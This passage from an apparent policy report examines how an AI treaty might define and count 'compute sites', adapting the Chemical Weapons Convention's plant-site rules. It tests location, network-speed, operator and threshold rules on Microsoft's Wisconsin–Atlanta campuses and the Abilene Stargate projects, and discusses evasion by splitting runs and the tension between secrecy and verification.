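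They also consider tracking chips more reliable than searching for buildings. Few companies make advanced chips, so monitors can follow deliveries from the factory. Inspectors can then count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to check that none leave. This still ties computing to places, but monitors find those places by following the chips and do not have to spot the buildings.

### Three tests on one pair of campuses

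Microsoft's campuses in Wisconsin and Atlanta are a useful test case. They are roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory*, and a dedicated fibre network joins them. Microsoft says it chose the distant second site for its available land and power. It describes the pair as the start of a network on which many sites can support one training job, but does not name a model that used both campuses at once in either of its accounts. For this comparison, we assume that a single company controls both.

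| Test | Wisconsin and Atlanta | When the answer changes | What an inspector could observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same location | Two sites | Only if the land or buildings change | Fences, buildings, power supply, cooling plant, number of chips |
| Network speed | One site | When the company changes the link | Switches, fibre connections, rated speeds, traffic |
| Joint work on one run | One site during a shared run, otherwise two | Whenever the company reassigns its chips | Job records, traffic, accounts from staff |

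#### Same location

The location test is the easiest to check. An inspector could compare a site plan with satellite images before travelling, then walk the boundary and count racks. The result would stay the same from one inspection to the next, much as it does for a chemical works.

Campuses much closer together than these two are harder to classify. If a company trains one model across four data-centre buildings within 20 km, they are four sites under a strict reading of contiguity. A definition could set a maximum distance between buildings, such as 50 km, but any figure would be arbitrary. Microsoft's pair would count as one site only if the limit were at least 700 miles, which would also group together many unrelated campuses.

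#### Network speed

Wisconsin and Atlanta would easily count as one site under a test of network speed. *Multicluster training* quotes a Microsoft executive who said the company's network between data centres can carry up to 400 terabits a second, more than a thousand times the 300 gigabits in the American reporting proposal of 2024.

The difficulty is deciding which linked campuses to include. The same network connects the two campuses to Microsoft's older supercomputers, and the company plans to add sites that are under construction. If every linked campus counts, the test can merge all of a company's data centres into one site that no team could inspect in a single visit. This would happen even if the company used the links only to move stored data.

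A speed threshold can also be too high to include chips that train together. DeepMind's run across four regions used links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, well below the speeds in existing definitions of a cluster. Li and colleagues found that the effect of a narrow link depends on the model and on how the developer divides the work. When they cut the link between two groups of chips to a sixteenth of full bandwidth, data parallelism was 28 per cent faster than pipeline parallelism for one kind of model. Pipeline parallelism was 49 per cent faster for another kind, which has many specialised parts called experts. So no single speed separates chips that can train together from chips that can't.

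An inspector could check the installed link fairly directly by reading the rated speeds of the switches and counting the fibres in use. A very fast link needs a lot of equipment. In Epoch AI's hypothetical network, each data centre has 240 large switches to connect to the others. The cable is less informative, since Microsoft built part of its network from fibre it had acquired years earlier. To learn how much data crosses the link, inspectors would need meters or network taps, which copy the traffic between chips for confidential analysis. Baker and colleagues list taps among the technologies that still need development.

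Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting network speed instead of using it to define a site. Chips in groups of 128, for example, could have fast connections to each other and very slow ones to everything else. Such a group could still answer users' questions with a trained text model, but it could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would check the physical limit without judging what the chips were doing. This would suit data centres that only run trained models, but not campuses like Microsoft's, which exist partly for training.

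#### Joint work on one run

This test comes closest to what matters for an agreement on AI. If the two campuses spend March to May training one model, they are one site in those months. If Wisconsin is then used for a new training run and Atlanta for answering users' questions, they are two sites again. Microsoft designed its network to shift work between campuses as needed, so the number of sites could change several times between yearly declarations. The boundary of a plant site, by contrast, stays the same when its products change.

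It is also unclear what counts as joint work. Developers often improve a model by having it produce many answers, scoring them, and adjusting its weights to favour the better ones. Atlanta could produce the answers while Wisconsin adjusted the weights. The traffic between them would be lighter than in ordinary training, yet Atlanta might do most of the computing. When the company Prime Intellect trained its model INTELLECT-2 this way over the internet, producing answers took four times as much computation as adjusting the weights. A definition that covered only the adjustment would leave out most of the computing.

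An inspector can learn little from the buildings, because a campus looks the same whichever job it is running. Scher and Thiergart propose that data centres keep a registry of what their chips do. Verifiers would re-run parts of the declared work in a data centre that all sides trust, then check that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. If two campuses shared a run, verifiers would have to reconcile their registries. Scher and Thiergart consider it difficult to tell what chips are doing from outside measurements such as power use, at least when a government is determined to deceive.

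People could fill some of the gap, because engineers who work on a shared run know that it spans two campuses. Baker and colleagues regard interviews and whistleblower programmes as simple enough to set up without new technology. The value of these measures is uncertain, because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are to their employer or government.

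## Who controls a compute site and what would be added up

The comparison of Wisconsin and Atlanta assumed that one company controls both campuses. Companies often divide control of a data centre. One may own the building, another may run the machines, a third may sell access to them, and a fourth may decide what they compute. A plant site must be under "one operational control", so a treaty that borrowed the phrase would have to define which of these companies has operational control.

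### Four possible operators

For chemical sites, American officials look for whoever is responsible for budgets, profits, production planning and decisions. One division head often has all these duties, but in a data centre they may be split among the landlord, the machine operator, the cloud provider (a company that sells computing time over the internet) and the customer.

| Who counts as the operator | What would form one site | Records that would prove it |
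|---|---|---|
| Owner of the building | Every chip in the landlord's buildings | Land register, leases |
| Operator of the machines | All the chips that one company installs, maintains and can switch off there | Invoices, serial numbers, maintenance logs, administrator accounts |
| Cloud provider | All the chips to which one company sells access, perhaps in buildings that others run | Sales contracts, capacity leases, bills |
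| Customer | The chips a customer is using at the time, from any number of providers | Bills, job records |

Ownership of a building rarely changes, and an inspector can check it in a public register. A customer's use of the chips is harder to check, because jobs can change every hour and the records are private files kept by the customer and the provider. But only the customer always knows which chips worked on the same model. If a customer rents 4,000 chips from each of three providers, it is using 12,000, and no provider can see the total.

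Three projects around Abilene, Texas, would be grouped differently under these tests. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* describes eight buildings with an estimated 1.02 million H100-equivalents in November 2026. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, but Oracle does not operate the facility. According to a press report quoted by the newsletter writer Siegler, the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own the site, and Oracle agreed to lease it for 15 years. Crusoe is also building an extension for Microsoft's chips, according to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion*. The third project, which Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* places 20 km from the original site, has the same chip owner and user but a different developer.

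| Project | H100-equivalents | Developer | Owner of the chips | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | 1.02 million, operating | Crusoe | Oracle | OpenAI |
| Abilene expansion | 1.48 million, planned for 2027 | Crusoe | Microsoft | Probably Microsoft |
| Stargate Shackelford | 3.62 million, planned for 2028 | Vantage | Oracle | OpenAI |

Crusoe's two projects would probably form one site of 2.5 million H100-equivalents if the developer counted as the operator, but they would be two sites if the chip owner did. A rule that grouped chips by owner or user and ignored distance would join Stargate Abilene to Shackelford, for a total of 4.6 million. Each project is far above any threshold under discussion, so here the choice of rule would affect who files the declaration and which buildings inspectors can enter. If Crusoe's projects were separate sites, a team visiting Oracle's machines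 would have no routine access to Microsoft's.

Control can also change before a site opens. The developers first planned the extension for OpenAI and Oracle, and Epoch AI notes reports that NVIDIA and Meta were interested before Microsoft took it. A boundary based on who owns the chips would have moved before any were installed.

A cloud provider resembles a toll manufacturer, which runs its own plant site while processing a customer's materials. In this comparison, a provider that maintains the machines and can switch them off would be the operator, and the customer's code and data would be the raw materials. The comparison is weaker when a customer rents whole machines and runs its own software on them, because the provider may know only that the chips are busy, while a toll manufacturer's staff generally know what they are making.

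European law already distinguishes these arrangements. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), which sets out the details of the EU's energy reporting, describes three kinds of data centre:

- In an *enterprise* data centre, one company runs the building and the computing for its own needs.
- In a *colocation* data centre, customers install and manage their own servers, and the operator sells them space, power, cooling and network access.
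- In a *co-hosting* data centre, the operator also supplies the servers, and customers run their own applications on them.

The data centre's operator must report in each case, even in a colocation building where the tenants own the machines. DIGITALEUROPE (2024), a technology trade association, questioned whether tenants could share even aggregated data with the operator. EUDCA, the data centre industry's association, made a similar complaint about a separate duty to report security incidents, arguing that colocation operators are strictly separated from their clients' servers and should not have to report what they do not control.

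Both associations represent companies that would have to report, but their argument has merit because a landlord cannot easily count chips in locked rooms. The European Commission partly accommodated colocation operators. For some figures in the first two reporting periods, operators could estimate how much of the floor area their data covered. They may also collect customers' figures through an anonymous internal system.

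The most workable definition of a compute site's operator is probably the company that installs and manages the machines. In a colocation building that is each tenant, and in a co-hosting building it is the provider. Inspectors could check on site that a company is the operator by matching serial numbers to invoices and asking staff to show that their accounts can shut the machines down.

### Shared power, cooling and networks

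The Chemical Weapons Convention counts utilities as common infrastructure, so a cooling plant that serves five tenants of a data centre would belong to each tenant's site, like a boiler house shared by four divisions, and the tenants would still have separate sites.

This seems right for power and cooling, since drawing on the same substation does not help two tenants train a model together. Inspectors would still want to see the shared equipment, because they could use it to check the tenants' figures. Five tenants with 3,000 H100s each would need about 20 megawatts at full load. If the building's meter regularly showed 30 megawatts, someone would have to explain the difference.

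Electricity use is only a rough measure of a site's computing power, because newer chips do more work per watt. By Epoch AI's estimates, the computing equipment at Stargate Abilene uses about 0.81 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, and the equipment planned for Shackelford would use 0.39. A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 13 megawatts if it used H100s, 8 with Abilene's chips and 4 with Shackelford's.

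Unlike a power supply, a fast network can turn separate groups of chips into one cluster. Suppose a landlord connects five tenants to its switches at 400 gigabits a second so that they can reach the internet. That exceeds the 300-gigabit limit in the 2024 proposal in the Federal Register, so their chips could count as one cluster, even though the tenants may be competitors that exchange no data. The duty to report would fall on whoever acquires, develops or comes into possession of the cluster, but no tenant possesses all of it.

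A definition could avoid this by counting only links between machines that the same operator manages, but it would then miss tenants that secretly cooperate. Records of the traffic between those tenants might reveal the cooperation, but could also reveal a good deal about how each tenant works.

The Convention's list of common infrastructure also includes "warehouse storage". A compute site that included its storeroom would cover spare chips, which a company could install after an inspection. Scher and colleagues would treat broken or surplus chips as working ones until the treaty's technical body had certified their destruction.

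### Yearly output, capacity and single runs

Chemical thresholds mostly measure yearly output. The Chemical Weapons Convention also defines "production capacity", roughly the yearly quantity a facility could make with the process it uses or plans to use, but it does not base the declaration thresholds for civilian plants on capacity.

Proposals for AI rely much more on capacity, and also on the size of single training runs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) treats the number of FLOP used in a training run as a proxy for what the resulting model may be able to do, and a cluster's speed as a sign of whether it could carry out a large run.

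At full speed, 10,000 H100s would perform about 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. The American proposal of 2024 also required notice of any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, an amount the same chips could perform in about 116 days.

| Measure | Can a state add it up over a site? | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity in H100-equivalents | Yes, by counting chips | The size of the site |
| Yearly FLOP or chip-hours | Yes, but training is mixed with other work | How busy the site is |
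| FLOP in one training run | Only the part done there | The scale and timing of a project |

#### Counting chips

Capacity is the easiest of these to add up, but the number of chips changes during the year. The European Commission uses a weighted average for its energy reports when the installed equipment changes. An average suits energy statistics but would leave a gap in a treaty. A site with 4,000 H100s for nine months and 24,000 for the other three would average 9,000, which is below a threshold of 10,000. But in those three months, 24,000 chips at full speed could perform about 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It would be safer to declare the highest number of chips on any day.

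#### Adding up a year's work

Yearly FLOP are the closest equivalent to tonnes. A site can add them up without counting anything twice, since each operation happens in one place. The total would include both training and answering users' questions, so a busy site that trained nothing could have the same total as one that trained a very large model.

#### Adding up a training run

FLOP are counted per run, not per site. If a campus completes four runs of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, its total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ is above the American figure, although no single run is. If another developer splits one run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP equally between two campuses, the run is above the figure, but neither campus is, at 6 × 10²⁵ each.

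The customer who orders the run has to report it. The proposal in the Federal Register put this duty on the person or company conducting the run, wherever the chips were, and covered the foreign branches of American companies. Owning a large cluster would have required a separate report, so OpenAI might have reported a run at Abilene while Oracle reported the chips.

Customers could divide a run among several companies to stay below the limit. Scher and Thiergart call spreading a run over many small clusters "structured training", by analogy with a way of evading limits in finance. In *Proving the Negative*, an article on lessons from arms control, Daley (2026) calls dividing a run among firms or countries a problem of accounting and attribution. He expects negotiators to argue over how to add up the pieces.

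They would also have to agree on what counts as one run. Scher and colleagues set separate limits for training and post-training, so a developer could use 9 × 10²³ FLOP for training and 9 × 10²² FLOP for post-training without exceeding either limit.

#### The cost to confidentiality

A chip count reveals the least, but it could still do harm. Daley warns that data on inventories and outages could show how quickly a state can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks are. Regular figures on use could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, even if each figure were a total.

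Checking a training run requires far more disclosure than a chemical company's yearly declaration, which contains mostly quantities and product codes, not recipes. For runs above 10²² FLOP, Scher and colleagues would require all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the FLOP used. Staff of the technical body would have supervised access, and inspectors could not take data away from the training facility.

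### An illustrative definition

The wording below is an illustration, and no government or organisation has proposed it.

1. A compute site is the local integration of one or more buildings or rooms that hold AI chips and are under one operational control. It includes common infrastructure, such as power supply, cooling, network rooms and chip storage.
2. Buildings are locally integrated if they stand on one property or on properties that touch.
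3. The company that installs the machines, manages them and can shut them down has operational control. It need not own the building or the chips.
4. Common infrastructure belongs to every site that it serves, but sharing it does not merge those sites.
5. The size of a site is the highest number of H100-equivalents present on any day of the calendar year, including chips in storage.
6. The state declares every site with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. If dedicated links connect several sites of one operator, and these exceed 10,000 together, the state declares each of them.
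7. If several sites on one property exceed 10,000 H100-equivalents together, the state declares the property, the total and the operators.

Points 1 to 4 adopt the Convention's definition of a plant site, with one interpretation of what "operational control" means for machines. Point 5 replaces yearly output with capacity. The second half of point 6 and all of point 7 have no equivalent in the Convention. They require extra declarations but don't change the boundary of each site, so inspectors would still visit one operator in one place.

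Point 7 does not require a landlord to inspect its tenants' locked rooms, because each tenant could report its chips directly to the government. The landlord could report who its tenants were and how much power it supplied, and the government would then add up the chips.

### Testing the definition on 34,000 H100-equivalents

Suppose a country has three places with AI chips:

- A developer has 6,000 H100-equivalents in one building and 5,000 in the building next door.
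- The same developer has 8,000 in another city, with a fast fibre link to the first two buildings.
- Five unrelated companies each keep 3,000 in a rented building, where they manage their own machines.

The table applies the threshold of 10,000 under different rules. The plant-site rule uses points 1 to 5 and the first sentence of point 6. The network rule counts chips together if links of more than 300 gigabits a second connect them. The five tenants are assumed to have no such links to one another.

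| Rule | Adjacent buildings (6,000 and 5,000) | Distant building (8,000) | Rented building (five tenants of 3,000) | Capacity reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each building counted alone | Not declared | Not declared | 15,000 declared | 15,000 |
| Plant-site rule | One site of 11,000 | Not declared | Not declared | 11,000 |
| Network rule | Part of one cluster of 19,000 | Part of the same cluster | Not declared | 19,000 |
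| National total | Included, without a location | Included, without a location | Included, without a location | 34,000 |
| All seven points | Site of 11,000 | Linked site of 8,000 | Property total of 15,000 | 34,000 |

The plant-site rule covers about a third of the country's capacity. It leaves out the rented building, which has more chips than the developer's two adjacent buildings. If the landlord bought the tenants' machines and rented them back as a service, the landlord would become the operator and the state would have to declare one site of 15,000 chips, even though no chips had moved.

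The network rule covers the connection between the developer's two locations, but the resulting cluster has two addresses. If the developer reduced the link's speed to 5 gigabits a second, the 8,000 chips would no longer be included in the declaration. Google DeepMind has trained a model across links that slow, but the model was small.

The national total covers everything if the government can make even small owners report. An outsider could subtract the declared site's 11,000 H100-equivalents and learn that 23,000 were elsewhere, but not whether they were in one undeclared campus or hundreds of small server rooms. The Convention's national totals leave the same uncertainty about undeclared tonnes.

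The seven points work well here partly because they were written with these three places in mind. If two companies with 8,000 each in different cities train a model together, the state declares neither site, because the sites have different operators and stand on different properties. The state would learn of the joint training only if the companies had to report the run.

### Too many small sites

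A lower threshold would catch those two companies, but it could produce a very long list. A country's capacity limits how many sites can exceed a given threshold. A country with 34,000 H100-equivalents can have at most three sites with more than 10,000 each, and at most 33 with more than 1,000. At Scher and colleagues' limit of 16, it could have 2,000 sites.

High thresholds could also let a government divide a large run among undeclared sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each, which together would have the 100,000 needed for a large run. If dividing the run made it 30 per cent more expensive, they think a government intent on cheating could easily afford it. None of the 20 would have to be declared under the first sentence of point 6.

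States could declare small sites without all of them being inspected, as they do for some chemical sites. A small compute site might only have to report its chip count and accept security cameras, which Scher and Thiergart consider much less invasive than re-running its work. Larger sites could face closer checks.

This would help with honest operators, who are probably the majority, but it would do little against a government that hides chips. Scher and Thiergart think a state that already had the chips could conceal clusters of 5,000 of them. They would rely on tracking chips from the factory, so a long list of small sites would be useful mainly for checking against the sales records.

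### Boundaries drawn for convenience

The developer in the example could transfer its building of 5,000 to a subsidiary with its own staff. The state would then have two sites of 6,000 and 5,000, neither above the threshold. Chemical companies can reorganise in the same way.

Point 7 is meant to cover this case, because the two buildings still stand on one property and together hold 11,000 chips. It would fail if the developer sold half the land and a public road ran between the buildings. Negotiators could add together the chips of companies with a common owner, but then they would have to define ownership as well as control.

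European energy reporting leaves a similar choice. Under the European Commission's rules, a group of structures can count as one data centre, but a campus can also contain several data centres that report separately. Suppose a campus has two buildings whose computing equipment needs 400 kilowatts each. If they count as one data centre, their total of 800 kilowatts is above the 500-kilowatt reporting threshold, but if they count as two, neither has to report.

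A ban on evasion would help where a company had already assembled the chips. The draft by Scher and colleagues also forbids owners to rotate small groups of chips among sites to defeat monitoring. Enforcing this would require proving the purpose of each move, and companies also move chips for ordinary reasons. The draft makes this easier by requiring 14 days' notice of any planned transfer and the technical body's approval. The Convention has no such requirement for a company that moves a reactor between two civilian plants.

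### Secrecy

Some governments and companies would object to declaring their computing sites at all. The objection is weak for the largest campuses, whose location and approximate capacity are already public. Epoch AI estimated the capacity of the Abilene campus from satellite and drone images, regulatory filings and company announcements. The European Commission (2026) has drafted a data centre label that would show each centre's name, type and operator.

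Disclosure could reveal more about smaller sites, since outsiders may not already know what they contain. The EU keeps figures for individual data centres confidential and publishes only national and EU-wide totals. The American proposal in the Federal Register also promised confidential treatment and described the information as extremely sensitive.

These protections keep information from competitors and the public, but under a treaty the recipients would include inspectors from rival states. Harack and colleagues regard the conflict between transparency and security as the central political challenge for some agreements. Daley describes how this conflict can escalate when a state that fears spying restricts what it discloses. The other side becomes less certain and demands more access, which increases the fear of spying.

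States could limit the harm from disclosure by declaring capacity in ranges, as they do for Schedule 3 chemicals. The developer's site of 11,000 might appear only as "10,000 to 30,000". Declaring one figure a year would also reveal less than the detailed register that Scher and colleagues propose. But inspectors would find it harder to notice missing chips.

Scher and Thiergart recommend against putting AI data centres in sensitive military facilities, because inspectors would then need access to those facilities. For sites that are already sensitive, Scher and colleagues would rely more on automated checks and give foreign inspectors less physical access.

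Ranges would not solve the problem for training runs, because verifiers need evidence of what the chips did. Harack and colleagues describe a separate, trusted data centre meant to let inspectors learn whether a rule was followed without seeing the code. Daley would also let the inspected side verify what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. He says it is unproven that such a system could withstand a determined government.
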